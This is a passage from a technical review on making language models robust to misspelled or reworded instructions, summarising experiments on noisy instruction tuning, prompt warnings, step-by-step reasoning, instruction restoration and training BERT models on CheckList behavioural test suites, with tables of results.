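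Tuning on noisy instructions at least did not reduce performance on clean ones. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well on BBH after tuning on instructions with all their words shuffled (62.3%) as after tuning on the originals (60.9%). Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the model can infer the task from the accompanying input. If so, this training could also teach a model to rely less on its instructions, which would be a disadvantage when the exact wording matters.

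### Warnings, reasoning and restatement

Changing the prompt requires no training. The simplest change is to tell the model that the input may contain typing errors, but this helped very little in Lee and Lee's experiment. On the misspelled examination questions, the warning changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.2 points. The model that gained most also improved by 1.3 points on correctly spelled questions, so the warning had not helped it with errors specifically. On Korean mathematics problems, the same approach lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 34.0% to 18.0% even when there were no typing errors. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant text helped somewhat more.

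Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised their accuracy on misspelled questions by one to seven points. It also raised their accuracy on correctly spelled ones, as these results for letters in the wrong order show, in percent:

| Model | Direct answer, no errors | Direct answer, errors | Reasoning, no errors | Reasoning, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 41.9 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 41.1 |
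| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 47.2 | 41.4 | 49.7 | 44.8 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 46.4 | 53.7 | 47.5 |

For three of the four models, errors lowered scores by more points with reasoning than without it. Reasoning therefore made the models more accurate but generally not more robust, much as in Brittlebench.

Because reasoning lengthens a model's output, Lee and Lee tried using it only for questions that seemed to contain errors. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to recognise misspelled questions. When such a classifier compared a misspelled question with a clean one, it ranked the misspelled one higher 91% to 94% of the time, even for types of error absent from its training data. Using it to decide when to reason shortened the output by an average of 37% and kept most of the benefit of reasoning on misspelled questions. However,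 A.X-3.1-Light scored 49.6% on clean questions with this method and 57.1% when it always reasoned, so part of the reduction came from skipping reasoning that would have helped. The method also needs access to the model's internal values, which commercial services do not normally provide.

A model can also repair a damaged instruction before following it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested this with Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. They searched for harmful misspellings and word replacements in the instruction and left the texts to be classified unchanged. If a₀ is the accuracy with the original instruction and a₁ the accuracy with the altered one, the relative loss is 1 − a₁/a₀. The table gives the average loss in percent:

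| Remedy | Misspellings | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Model restores the instruction | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Model restores it up to five times | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuned model restores it up to five times | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Training to represent both versions alike | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Replacing words with more probable ones | 11.0 | 18.2 |

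Restoration removed about four fifths of the loss from misspellings but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words. A misspelling usually leaves enough of the word to identify it. But when "evaluate the sentiment" becomes "estimating the emotion", the new words are real ones, and the model cannot recover the original. Replacing words with more probable ones made performance worse, presumably because the most probable word is often not the one the writer meant.

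The fine-tuned version has an advantage that it might not have on other instructions, because part of its training material came from the same collection as the test instructions. The method is also of limited use to a developer who writes one fixed instruction and can proofread it. Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether restoration works as well on users' questions, which are different every time.

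### Training on the tests themselves

When a behavioural test exposes a weakness, an obvious next step is to train the system on similar cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, tried this with BERT models and the CheckList suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and SQuAD, using some cases for training and others for testing. To find out whether the gains carried over to behaviours the model had not been trained on, they repeated the training many times, each time leaving out one behaviour or all the behaviours belonging to one capability, and tested the model on those.

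Their score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the suite and the accuracy on ordinary data, so a model needs both. The following results are for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases:

| Task | Without test cases | Behaviours seen in training | Behaviour left out | Capability left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
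| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| SQuAD | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

For SQuAD, almost none of the gain from training carried over to a new behaviour, and the score for a new capability was lower than before. The second column of scores doesn't show this, because all three models appear repaired there. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 24 combinations of training data and method. Of these, 20 significantly improved the sentiment score on capabilities left out of training, seven improved the score for duplicate questions, and none improved the score for SQuAD.

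Training a model on one behaviour can make it worse at a related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained on only one of these patterns can learn to give every pair of this form the same label, and it will then get every pair of the other pattern wrong.

Continuing the training on test cases alone was much riskier. The share of ordinary SQuAD questions that the model answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, although it still did very well on the suite. Some of these models answered the simple labelled questions correctly but returned the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing on ordinary questions and invariance tests. Constant answers like these pass invariance tests. A sentiment model trained on invariance and directional tests without any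 labelled examples classified 95% of ordinary film-review sentences as negative, when only 47% were. Mixing ordinary data into the training largely prevented this collapse.

Once a model has been trained on some cases from a behavioural test suite, the remaining cases are no longer a fair test, because they come from the same templates and the model can pass them by recognising the template. CheckList's failure rates were informative because failure on a few simple sentences about negation suggested a wider problem with negation. If the model has been trained on those sentences, passing them no longer suggests a wider ability. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with the methods available in 2023. A team that does so anyway needs to leave all tests of some capabilities out of the training data and measure progress on those capabilities, along with accuracy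 on ordinary text.
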